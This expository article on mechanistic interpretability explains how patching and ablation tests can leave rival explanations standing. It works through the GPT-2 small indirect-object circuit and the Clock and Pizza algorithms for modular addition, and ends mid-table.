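# Rival mechanistic explanations of neural networks that fit the same evidence: the documented cases

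## How a mechanistic explanation is built and tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights until the outputs are right, but nobody writes down the procedure that the weights carry out. Researchers try to recover it by identifying the parts of the network that matter for a task and describing what each part does. They then alter those parts to test whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. An explanation that passes these tests may still be incomplete. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that an explanation may identify a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

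Several times since 2022, researchers have proposed two explanations that contradict each other but fit the same experiments. To judge such a pair, readers need to know something about what the experiments do to a network and have a clear idea of what counts as a contradiction.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the disputed cases concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

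The network cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Twelve layers follow, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in all. Every one of these components takes the stream as its input, computes a vector and adds the result back to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At the end it is simply a sum:

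h₁₂ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

Here h₀ is the starting vector and each Attn term is the total output of one layer's twelve heads.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the last word of the prompt, "to", a head computes a query vector, and at every position up to and including that one, it computes a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head then sums the value vectors using those weights and maps the total back to 768 numbers. A head that puts nearly all its weight on "Mary" can therefore copy the name to the position where the answer has to appear. An MLP layer instead works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the stream to 3,072 numbers, a nonlinear function acts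 on each of them (the layer's neurons), and a second matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at "to" into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The usual measure on the Mary prompt is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Because the final conversion is linear, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logit difference also splits into a sum with a term for each component. These terms show which heads push directly towards "Mary", but they leave out indirect effects. For example, a head in layer 3 may matter only because a head in layer 9 uses its output. To detect indirect effects, researchers have to intervene on the network.

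Researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections proposed to carry out the task. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, and any subset of them is in principle a candidate.

### Patching and ablation

The main tool is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains step by step. A researcher runs the network on a second prompt that differs from the original in one respect, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and saves its activations (internal values). The researcher then runs the original prompt again, but replaces the output of a single head with the value saved from the second prompt, and measures how far the logit difference falls. The researcher repeats this for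 each of the 144 heads. A large fall means that the head's output differs between the two prompts and that the answer depends on the difference.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. A head that only signals that a name comes next gives much the same output on both prompts, so patching it has little or no effect. If the second prompt replaced all the names instead of swapping the giver, the experiment would detect different heads.

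The direction of patching also matters. Inserting values from the altered prompt into the original run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while inserting values from the original prompt into the altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two imaginary heads, A and B, that feed a third component. If that component needs both heads, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If it needs only one of them, disrupting a single head has no effect, and restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Two researchers who patch in opposite directions could therefore list different parts for the same network without either making a mistake. Real networks contain the second arrangement, with backup heads that take over when a main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite experiments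 in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Ablation replaces a component's output to see what depends on it. The three common replacements are zero, the component's average output over many inputs, and its output on another, randomly chosen input (resampling). To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare its performance with the full network's, a measure called faithfulness. In a stricter test, called completeness, they remove the same parts from both the circuit and the full network and check whether the two still match.

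Each replacement can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary. A neuron whose output stays around 2.5 on every input may serve later layers as a constant, and setting it to zero removes that constant. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports such a case. Zeroing twelve selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, cut its logit difference on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. This is the usual evidence that a group of neurons matters for a task. But replacing the same twelve outputs with their averages, or with their values on other capital questions, had almost no effect. Their outputs barely varied from one question to the next, so they could hardly have carried the name of any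 particular city.

Averaging and resampling avoid that problem because they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, but both can still put the network in a state it would not normally reach. Suppose a component's outputs lie on a ring, with one point for each day of the week. Their average is the centre of the ring, a value the component never produces. Resampling inserts only values that the component does produce, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) cites as an advantage. However, the rest of the network is still processing a different prompt, so the inserted value may be combined with activations it would never normally occur with.

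*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a disc to show how patching can combine natural activations into an unnatural one. If a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, √2·r from the centre. The same happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the difference. It is dangerous when the unnatural activation triggers a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway happens to produce the predicted answer.

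In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) altered four language models by planting computational routes that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Many interventions then gave the expected answer through the planted route. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models (Pythia is a family of openly released language models), at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on single units outside their normal range. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check is unreliable for routes in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

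### Subspaces and sparse autoencoders

An explanation can name subspaces as well as heads and neurons. A subspace is a direction, or a set of directions, within a vector of activations. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, and the matrices around it, would not change the network's behaviour, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Information sits in subspaces, and researchers can patch a subspace on its own. For a direction v of length one, an original activation h and a saved activation s, the patched value is h + ((s − h)·v)v, which replaces the component of h along v with that of s and leaves the rest of h unchanged. To find v, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. The search can mistakenly settle on a mixture of two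 directions, one that varies between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could change the output but does not vary between the inputs studied.

Sparse autoencoders provide a different choice of units, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to approximate each activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary: h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, the d's are the dictionary vectors, and the f's are their coefficients, most of which training pushes to zero on any given input. A feature is one dictionary vector together with the pattern of inputs that activates it. For example, one feature might be active on names that have already occurred in the sentence. Grant and colleagues found that the rebuilt activations differ measurably from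 natural ones, so putting them back into the network is itself an intervention.

### What makes two explanations rivals

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call two explanations incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same style but propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. Feature dictionaries may also be incompatible, if they divide up the same activations in ways that do not match. Explanations that differ only in detail can both be true, as when one names a head and another names a direction inside that head's output.

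Méloux and colleagues also showed how common rival explanations can be. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), and then checked every possible circuit. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. Large language models may not behave like such a small network, but the result shows that passing the standard tests is not enough to single out one explanation.

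Two explanations that name different sets of heads can both be true if each claims only that its heads are enough to produce the answer, but they conflict if each claims to have found the heads the network uses. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that researchers commonly write of "the IOI circuit", as though there were only one.

It also matters whether the two explanations are about the same trained network. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the IOI task thousands of times, varying the settings only among those already used in published work. Among the runs that produced a result, the most common conclusion (41%) was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it is in late layers. These conclusions conflict even though they are about the same network.

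Explanations of separately trained networks can differ and both be correct. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared language models that shared an architecture and a training recipe and differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose patched values carry the answer from one prompt to another with a success rate above 95%. The set had two heads in some models and three in others. A correct account of one model can therefore include two heads and a correct account of another three. Together, these accounts refute only the claim that every network trained this way solves the task in the same way. Discussions of rival explanations often confuse such cases with disagreements about a single network, so it helps to check first which model's weights each side examined.

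### How a conflict can end

A test can distinguish two accounts only where they predict different results, and the original experiments may not cover those cases. For the Mary prompt, for example, one lookup rule returns the name that occurs only once, while another returns whichever name comes first.

| Prompt | Name that occurs once | First name |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary |
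| When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob gave a book to | Alice | Alice |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John |

A researcher who tests only prompts like the top two cannot tell the rules apart. Patching does not help either, because both rules predict "Alice" when the researcher copies the stored answer from the Alice prompt into the Mary prompt. The bottom prompt does separate them. It is a simple off-distribution test, meaning a test on inputs (or internal states) unlike those used to develop the explanation.

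Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created the same situation in real networks by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, or had unequal numbers, so a counting rule and a nesting rule gave identical labels. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, some networks followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule.

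A few networks labelled the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They cannot have used that rule on the familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative ones wrong. So an off-distribution failure refutes an explanation that is meant to cover the new inputs. An explanation meant to describe only the original inputs may still be correct, and testing it then requires an intervention on those inputs.

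Alternatively, both explanations may turn out to describe one mechanism, which is supported if the differences between them do not affect the computation. Makou and colleagues compared circuits found on rare words with circuits found on common words. They tested whether each circuit worked on the other's inputs, whether the connections found in only one circuit were especially important for its own inputs, and whether internal values recorded on one kind of input could replace those recorded on the other. Such tests could miss a real difference, so the researchers also trained small networks on a task with two separate rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pairing. In six of these networks, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests correctly identified two mechanisms.

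The network may instead contain several mechanisms, in which case each explanation correctly describes one of them but is wrong as an account of the whole. Low overlap between two circuits (the connections they share, divided by all the connections found in either) does not establish that there are several mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several low-overlap circuits can all be faithful to one task, because in a large network different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same total. Better evidence would be that each proposed mechanism contributes to the answer in ordinary runs, and that each keeps working when researchers disable the other. The first condition is essential because a backup head that acts only after an ablation would pass the second. Two mechanisms might also handle different inputs, as the copying and recall rules did.

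Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions show how hard this evidence can be to interpret. Patching twelve neurons changed the model's answer on 28 questions across three models. On 17 of those questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. The neurons' individual effects were nearly additive, so the two subsets may be parts of one pooled effect rather than the two mechanisms they resemble. Many different subsets would then have enough combined effect to change the answer.

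## The 2022 indirect-object circuit and the completeness test it failed

In the earliest documented case, a single paper contained two competing circuits for the same task, completing prompts like the Mary prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, and proposed three numerical criteria for judging a circuit. This 26-head circuit failed the hardest test of one criterion, completeness. A simpler circuit with half as many heads failed that test about as badly, but came closer to the full model's performance.

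### The task and the proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates. The two names appear in either order, so always picking the first name would be right only half the time. Across 100,000 prompts, the network gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

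The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the text (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the heads that carry out these steps, the researchers used a variant of activation patching that they call path patching. It replaces a head's activation with the one from a second prompt, but lets the change reach a chosen destination only along direct routes that don't pass through other heads. They worked backwards, starting with the logits as the destination, then using the inputs of the heads they had just found, and so on to the early layers.

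The second prompt in each pair used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The same three-name prompts supplied the average values for ablations. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so replacing the output of a head that detects repetition with its average over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

### How the heads pass on the answer

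The 26 heads fall into seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that the word before is "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" and signal that "John" is a repeat |
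| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | replace the name movers after an ablation |

On the Mary prompt, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce the same result less directly, by matching the second "John" with the information that the previous-token heads left at "went". At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here "John") put about half of their attention on the second "John" and write the information there into the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary", with an average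 weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues separately checked that the name movers copy names in general. They passed the internal representation of a name through each head's weights, as if the head were attending only to that name, and looked at which tokens would get the highest logits. For the name movers, the name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

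Step 2 of the algorithm could work in two ways. The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers which name to avoid, or which position. On ordinary prompts both instructions exclude the same word, so the researchers built prompts on which they conflict and patched the S-inhibition outputs from those prompts into normal runs. Let P be 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. Let T be 1 when the name information is correct, 0 when it is unrelated to the prompt and −1 when it gives the other name. The logit difference was then roughly

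2.31P + 0.99T

Reversing the position alone made the network prefer "John", with a logit difference of −0.99. Reversing the name alone still left "Mary" ahead, at 1.77. In this case, a further intervention separated two accounts that fitted the same prompts, and both proved partly right. The heads pass on information about position more than about the name, so "discard the repeated name" only loosely describes what happens.

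### Negative and backup name movers

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the network to hedge, so that it loses less when a confident guess is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on general web text and found a broader function. When earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a repeated "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for "war". An ablation that spared only this behaviour preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. On an IOI prompt, the right answer is a word from earlier in the text, so the same behaviour lowers the right answer's logit.

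Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once to look for copies they might have missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated network showed that other heads were now writing the answer. The researchers kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the last two attend mainly to "John".

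The negative heads also contribute to this recovery. Once the name movers are gone, there is less to suppress, so these heads push "Mary" down less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose after the ablation, and attributed 39% of the total rise to the two negative heads. Much of the recovery that seems to come from spare name movers therefore comes from weaker suppression.

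Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation, called self-repair, in several families of language models when they ablated single heads on general text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Its cause is still unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so might favour backup components. But McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so at least that part of the recovery does not require dropout.

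### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Self-repair makes it harder to test a circuit. A circuit without backup heads can still perform the task well, so its performance doesn't show that they are missing. Wang and colleagues designed their three criteria with this in mind.

M is the full model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when researchers ablate every attention head outside the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit with a set of its parts, K, also ablated.

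- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, the incompleteness score, should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The paper illustrates them with a model that contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so the model succeeds if either one works. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only C₁ gets F(C₁) = 3 = F(M), a perfect score for faithfulness. Let K be all of C₁. Removing K from the circuit leaves nothing, so F(C₁ \ K) = 0, but removing it from the model leaves C₂ intact, so F(M \ K) = 3. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3, which is the maximum possible.

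C₁ and C₂ together form a complete circuit. It is also minimal, but only because the definition allows a set K of other components to be removed before each part is tested. Removing one part of C₁ on its own changes nothing, since C₂ still works. If K is C₂, removing that part reduces the logit difference from 3 to 0.

A second researcher might have found only C₂. The two researchers would then have perfectly faithful circuits with no component in common, and each would be wrong to call theirs the circuit the model uses. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argue that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be nearly unique. If so, completeness is the natural way to decide between faithful rivals, and the IOI circuit's failure on the completeness test matters more because later searches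 found almost non-overlapping faithful circuits for the same task.

### What the tests found

The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only the attention heads, because the researchers left the MLP layers in place. Ablating every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model relies on those layers for something the explanation does not cover.

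All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some narrowly. With the other three S-inhibition heads ablated, removing head 7.9 cut the circuit's logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. With the set K chosen for backup head 9.0 ablated, removing that head cut the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness is much harder to check because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled these in three ways. When they removed random subsets, or whole classes such as all the name movers, the circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. They then used a greedy search that built the removed set K one head at a time, choosing from a few random candidates at each step to increase the difference between circuit and model. This search found removals with an incompleteness score of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the logit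 difference by which the full model originally favored the correct name.

The sets of heads that produced these scores are hard to interpret. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and others are similarly mixed. They show that the circuit does not predict how the model behaves when heads are knocked out, but not what the circuit is missing.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and only two heads each from the duplicate-token and induction classes. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's, probably because its omissions partly cancel. The negative heads lower the logit difference (ablating both raised the larger circuit's to 4.07), while the backup heads raise it. The smaller circuit did badly when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads,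 because the full model had spare heads that could compensate and the circuit did not. Under the greedy search, both circuits reached similarly high incompleteness scores.

The 13-head circuit therefore does better on faithfulness, and the 26-head circuit does better on the easier completeness tests. The greedy search results count against both, though how much they matter depends on what the explanation is for. Hanna and colleagues object that it is unclear which ablations are sensible. A network that has lost five heads from three classes is in a state that never occurs in use, and an explanation of the intact network need not cover it. But Wang and colleagues set out to include every component the model uses for the task, and a score of 3.09 fails that standard.

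More computing power would allow a more thorough search. He and colleagues have since tested all 16,384 subsets of GPT-2 small's 14 most influential heads on this task, and found that at least three heads are needed to carry the answer from one prompt to another. But a set can pass that test even if it leaves out spare heads, so the result does not show which heads a complete circuit would include.

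### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict when the network would fail. If the network finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The share of prompts on which the network rated the wrong name more likely rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the inserted sentence was about the giver instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

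This is good evidence that the network relies on repetition, but much weaker evidence for the particular circuit, because any mechanism that detects repeated names would lead to the same prediction. The 13-head circuit leads to it too, since it also contains duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

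The result also shows that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. When both names occur twice, step 2 discards both and leaves nothing to output, yet the network still ranked the right name higher on 76.6% of the prompts, so it must be using some other information. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which cannot happen on the original prompts, but they did not explain it. The test also does not explain why the network goes wrong on 0.7% of ordinary prompts.

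### Why patching in one direction misses parallel routes

The OR example was hypothetical, but it describes a weakness in the usual way of searching for circuits. Most methods start from a normal run, disrupt one connection at a time and discard it if the output barely changes. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treated a component's inputs as a logic gate to analyse what such a search can find. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums their effects.

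They built a toy network in which two heads, A and B, feed one component. An ablated head outputs 0 and an active head outputs 1, except in the ADDER version, where an active B outputs 1.5. The component receives the sum of the two outputs, x.

| Gate | Component's output | Both active | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
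| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The AND and OR rows quantify Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two imaginary heads. Disrupting a normal run reveals the inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, and restoring a disrupted run does the reverse. Both methods detect the inputs of an ADDER gate.

Some searches make each removal permanent before testing the next connection. On the OR gate, a search that tests A first removes it, then keeps B because B is now essential. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Both resulting circuits are faithful but contain different heads, so the order of testing alone can produce rival circuits from a single network.

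Chen and colleagues recommend searching in both directions, which made repeated searches on the IOI task agree more. Compared with only disrupting normal runs, it reduced the average difference between two searches' 1,000-connection circuits by about 22 connections for a greedy method and about 90 for a method that learns which connections to keep. Faithfulness hardly changed, so the improvement could not have been detected by measuring faithfulness alone.

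Comparing the two directions also suggests which gate each connection belongs to. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates mostly joined heads of different classes. These labels are approximate because the method assumes that searches in the two directions should keep the same number of connections. Chen and colleagues also use an easier test of completeness than Wang and colleagues do. They remove the whole circuit and check that the model fails the task. A circuit with only one input to each AND gate could pass that test without being able to perform the task.

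Backup heads only partly fit the OR pattern. In the toy network both heads are active in a normal run, whereas a backup head does less while the name movers are working. Restoring a head means inserting its value from a normal run, which has no effect if the head was doing nothing in that run. Both directions of patching would then miss it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*: a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head on any measure that examines heads one at a time in the intact network.

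The backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute even in normal runs. Gong and colleagues found that together they added 0.57 directly to a logit difference of 2.57, and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that patching the backups lowered the logit difference by 0.74, while patching the name movers lowered it by only 0.14. They compare this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, but the second would have broken it anyway, so the first throw seems to make no difference. When the researchers held samples of later heads at their original values to stop them compensating, patching the name movers had the larger effect, lowering the logit difference by 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups. These measurements weaken the best defence of the 13-head circuit, which is that backup heads matter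 only in a damaged network.

Gong and colleagues also repeated the completeness test for one removal. They removed the three name movers from the circuit and from the full model, then compared how far the logit difference fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. They then ranked heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew once the name movers were gone. Adding the top eight to the circuit without backups reduced the discrepancy to 0.24. Adding eight heads from a cruder ranking instead, based only on the size of each head's effect after the removal, reduced it to 0.18. Yet removing those eight from the full model along with the name movers had an effect on its output much less like that of removing the documented backups. The set that scored best on this single-removal test therefore did not best reproduce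 the backups' role.

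## Two algorithms proposed for modular addition in 2023

Nobody has written out everything GPT-2 small computes on the Mary prompt, so researchers judge its circuits largely by what happens when they remove attention heads. Modular addition is a much smaller problem, and researchers can write a proposed algorithm as a formula and compare it with every output the network can produce.

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. A network trained on this task takes two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and outputs a logit for each possible answer c. In 2023, researchers described two algorithms that such networks might use, the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles and give the right answers, but they combine the two numbers differently.

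### The evidence for the Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delay grokking, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues tried to explain it by working out what the network had learned.

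A network looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input number. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings placed the numbers on several circles at once. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. When k = 1, the numbers run round in order, as on a clock face. When k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before.

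The Clock adds the angles of a and b. The network has only their sines and cosines, so it needs two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of a new point, at the angle of the sum. Going past a full turn brings the point back round, which takes care of the remainder. Each candidate answer c has a point of its own, (cos wc, sin wc), and its logit is the dot product of the two points:

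Clock logit = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, but a single circle barely separates some wrong answers from it. With p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so its logits from the two circles add up to about 0.01, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

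The identities multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. A linear layer cannot do this, but an attention head can, because it multiplies a value vector computed from one number by a weight that depends on both. In two of the network's four heads, the weights and the value vectors varied at the same frequency, so their products contained the terms used in the identities. The other two heads seemed only to amplify the embeddings.

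Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm at each stage. The matrix that converts the MLP neurons' outputs into logits consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. Along the directions this matrix uses, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' outputs. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in a single frequency. A weighted sum of five Clock logits explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's predictions much worse, while keeping only those five improved them.

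They repeated the analysis on networks with other seeds, depths, moduli and amounts of training data. They concluded that, among the networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), every one that generalised used some version of this algorithm. The Clock formula fit some networks much less closely. In one network, trained on 80% of the pairs, it explained only 64% of the variance in the logits.

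### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network would do if its attention heads could not multiply. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In Model A, they fixed every attention weight at one, so the attention layer could only add information from the two positions. Model B had ordinary attention. Both models learned the task and represented the numbers as points on circles.

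The paper's explanation of Model A is that it takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points:

midpoint = ½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same answer share a line, but their midpoints can fall on either side of the centre, so each answer has two opposite slices of the disc. These slices give the algorithm its name.

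To find the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b))

The dot product with the point for c then gives

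Pizza logit ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The MLP layer can easily compute absolute values because its neurons use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks spread this computation across more than two neurons. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found that the combined output of 44 neurons serving one circle closely followed the required doubled-angle wave.

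The two formulas differ only in the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when a and b coincide and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite. The Clock gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair, while the Pizza gives it a lower logit when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

### One sum worked both ways

Zhong and colleagues illustrate both algorithms on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. For example, 11 + 6 = 5 on this clock. 11 is at 330° and 6 is at 180°, so their points are (0.866, −0.5) and (−1, 0).

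The Clock computes the cosine of the sum as 0.866 × (−1) − (−0.5) × 0 = −0.866, and the sine as (−0.5) × (−1) + 0.866 × 0 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 150°, which is 5 o'clock. The answer 5 scores 1, and its neighbours, 4 and 6, each score 0.87.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two inputs' points, (−0.067, −0.25). Here |x| − |y| is −0.183, and the second combination of absolute values is 0.095. Together they give an angle of 153°. This is slightly off because the doubling is approximate, but it is still nearest to 5. The answer 5 scores 0.21, and 6 comes second with 0.18. The sum 2 + 3 has the same answer, but 5 scores 0.77 because the two points are close together and their midpoint is near the edge of the circle.

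The method breaks down completely for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come very close. One example is 40 + 30 modulo 59, which makes 11. Model A relied mainly on three circles, with frequencies 3, 17 and 44:

| Frequency | Angle between 40 and 30 | Clock score for 11 | Pizza score for 11 |
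|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 177° | 1 | 0.03 |
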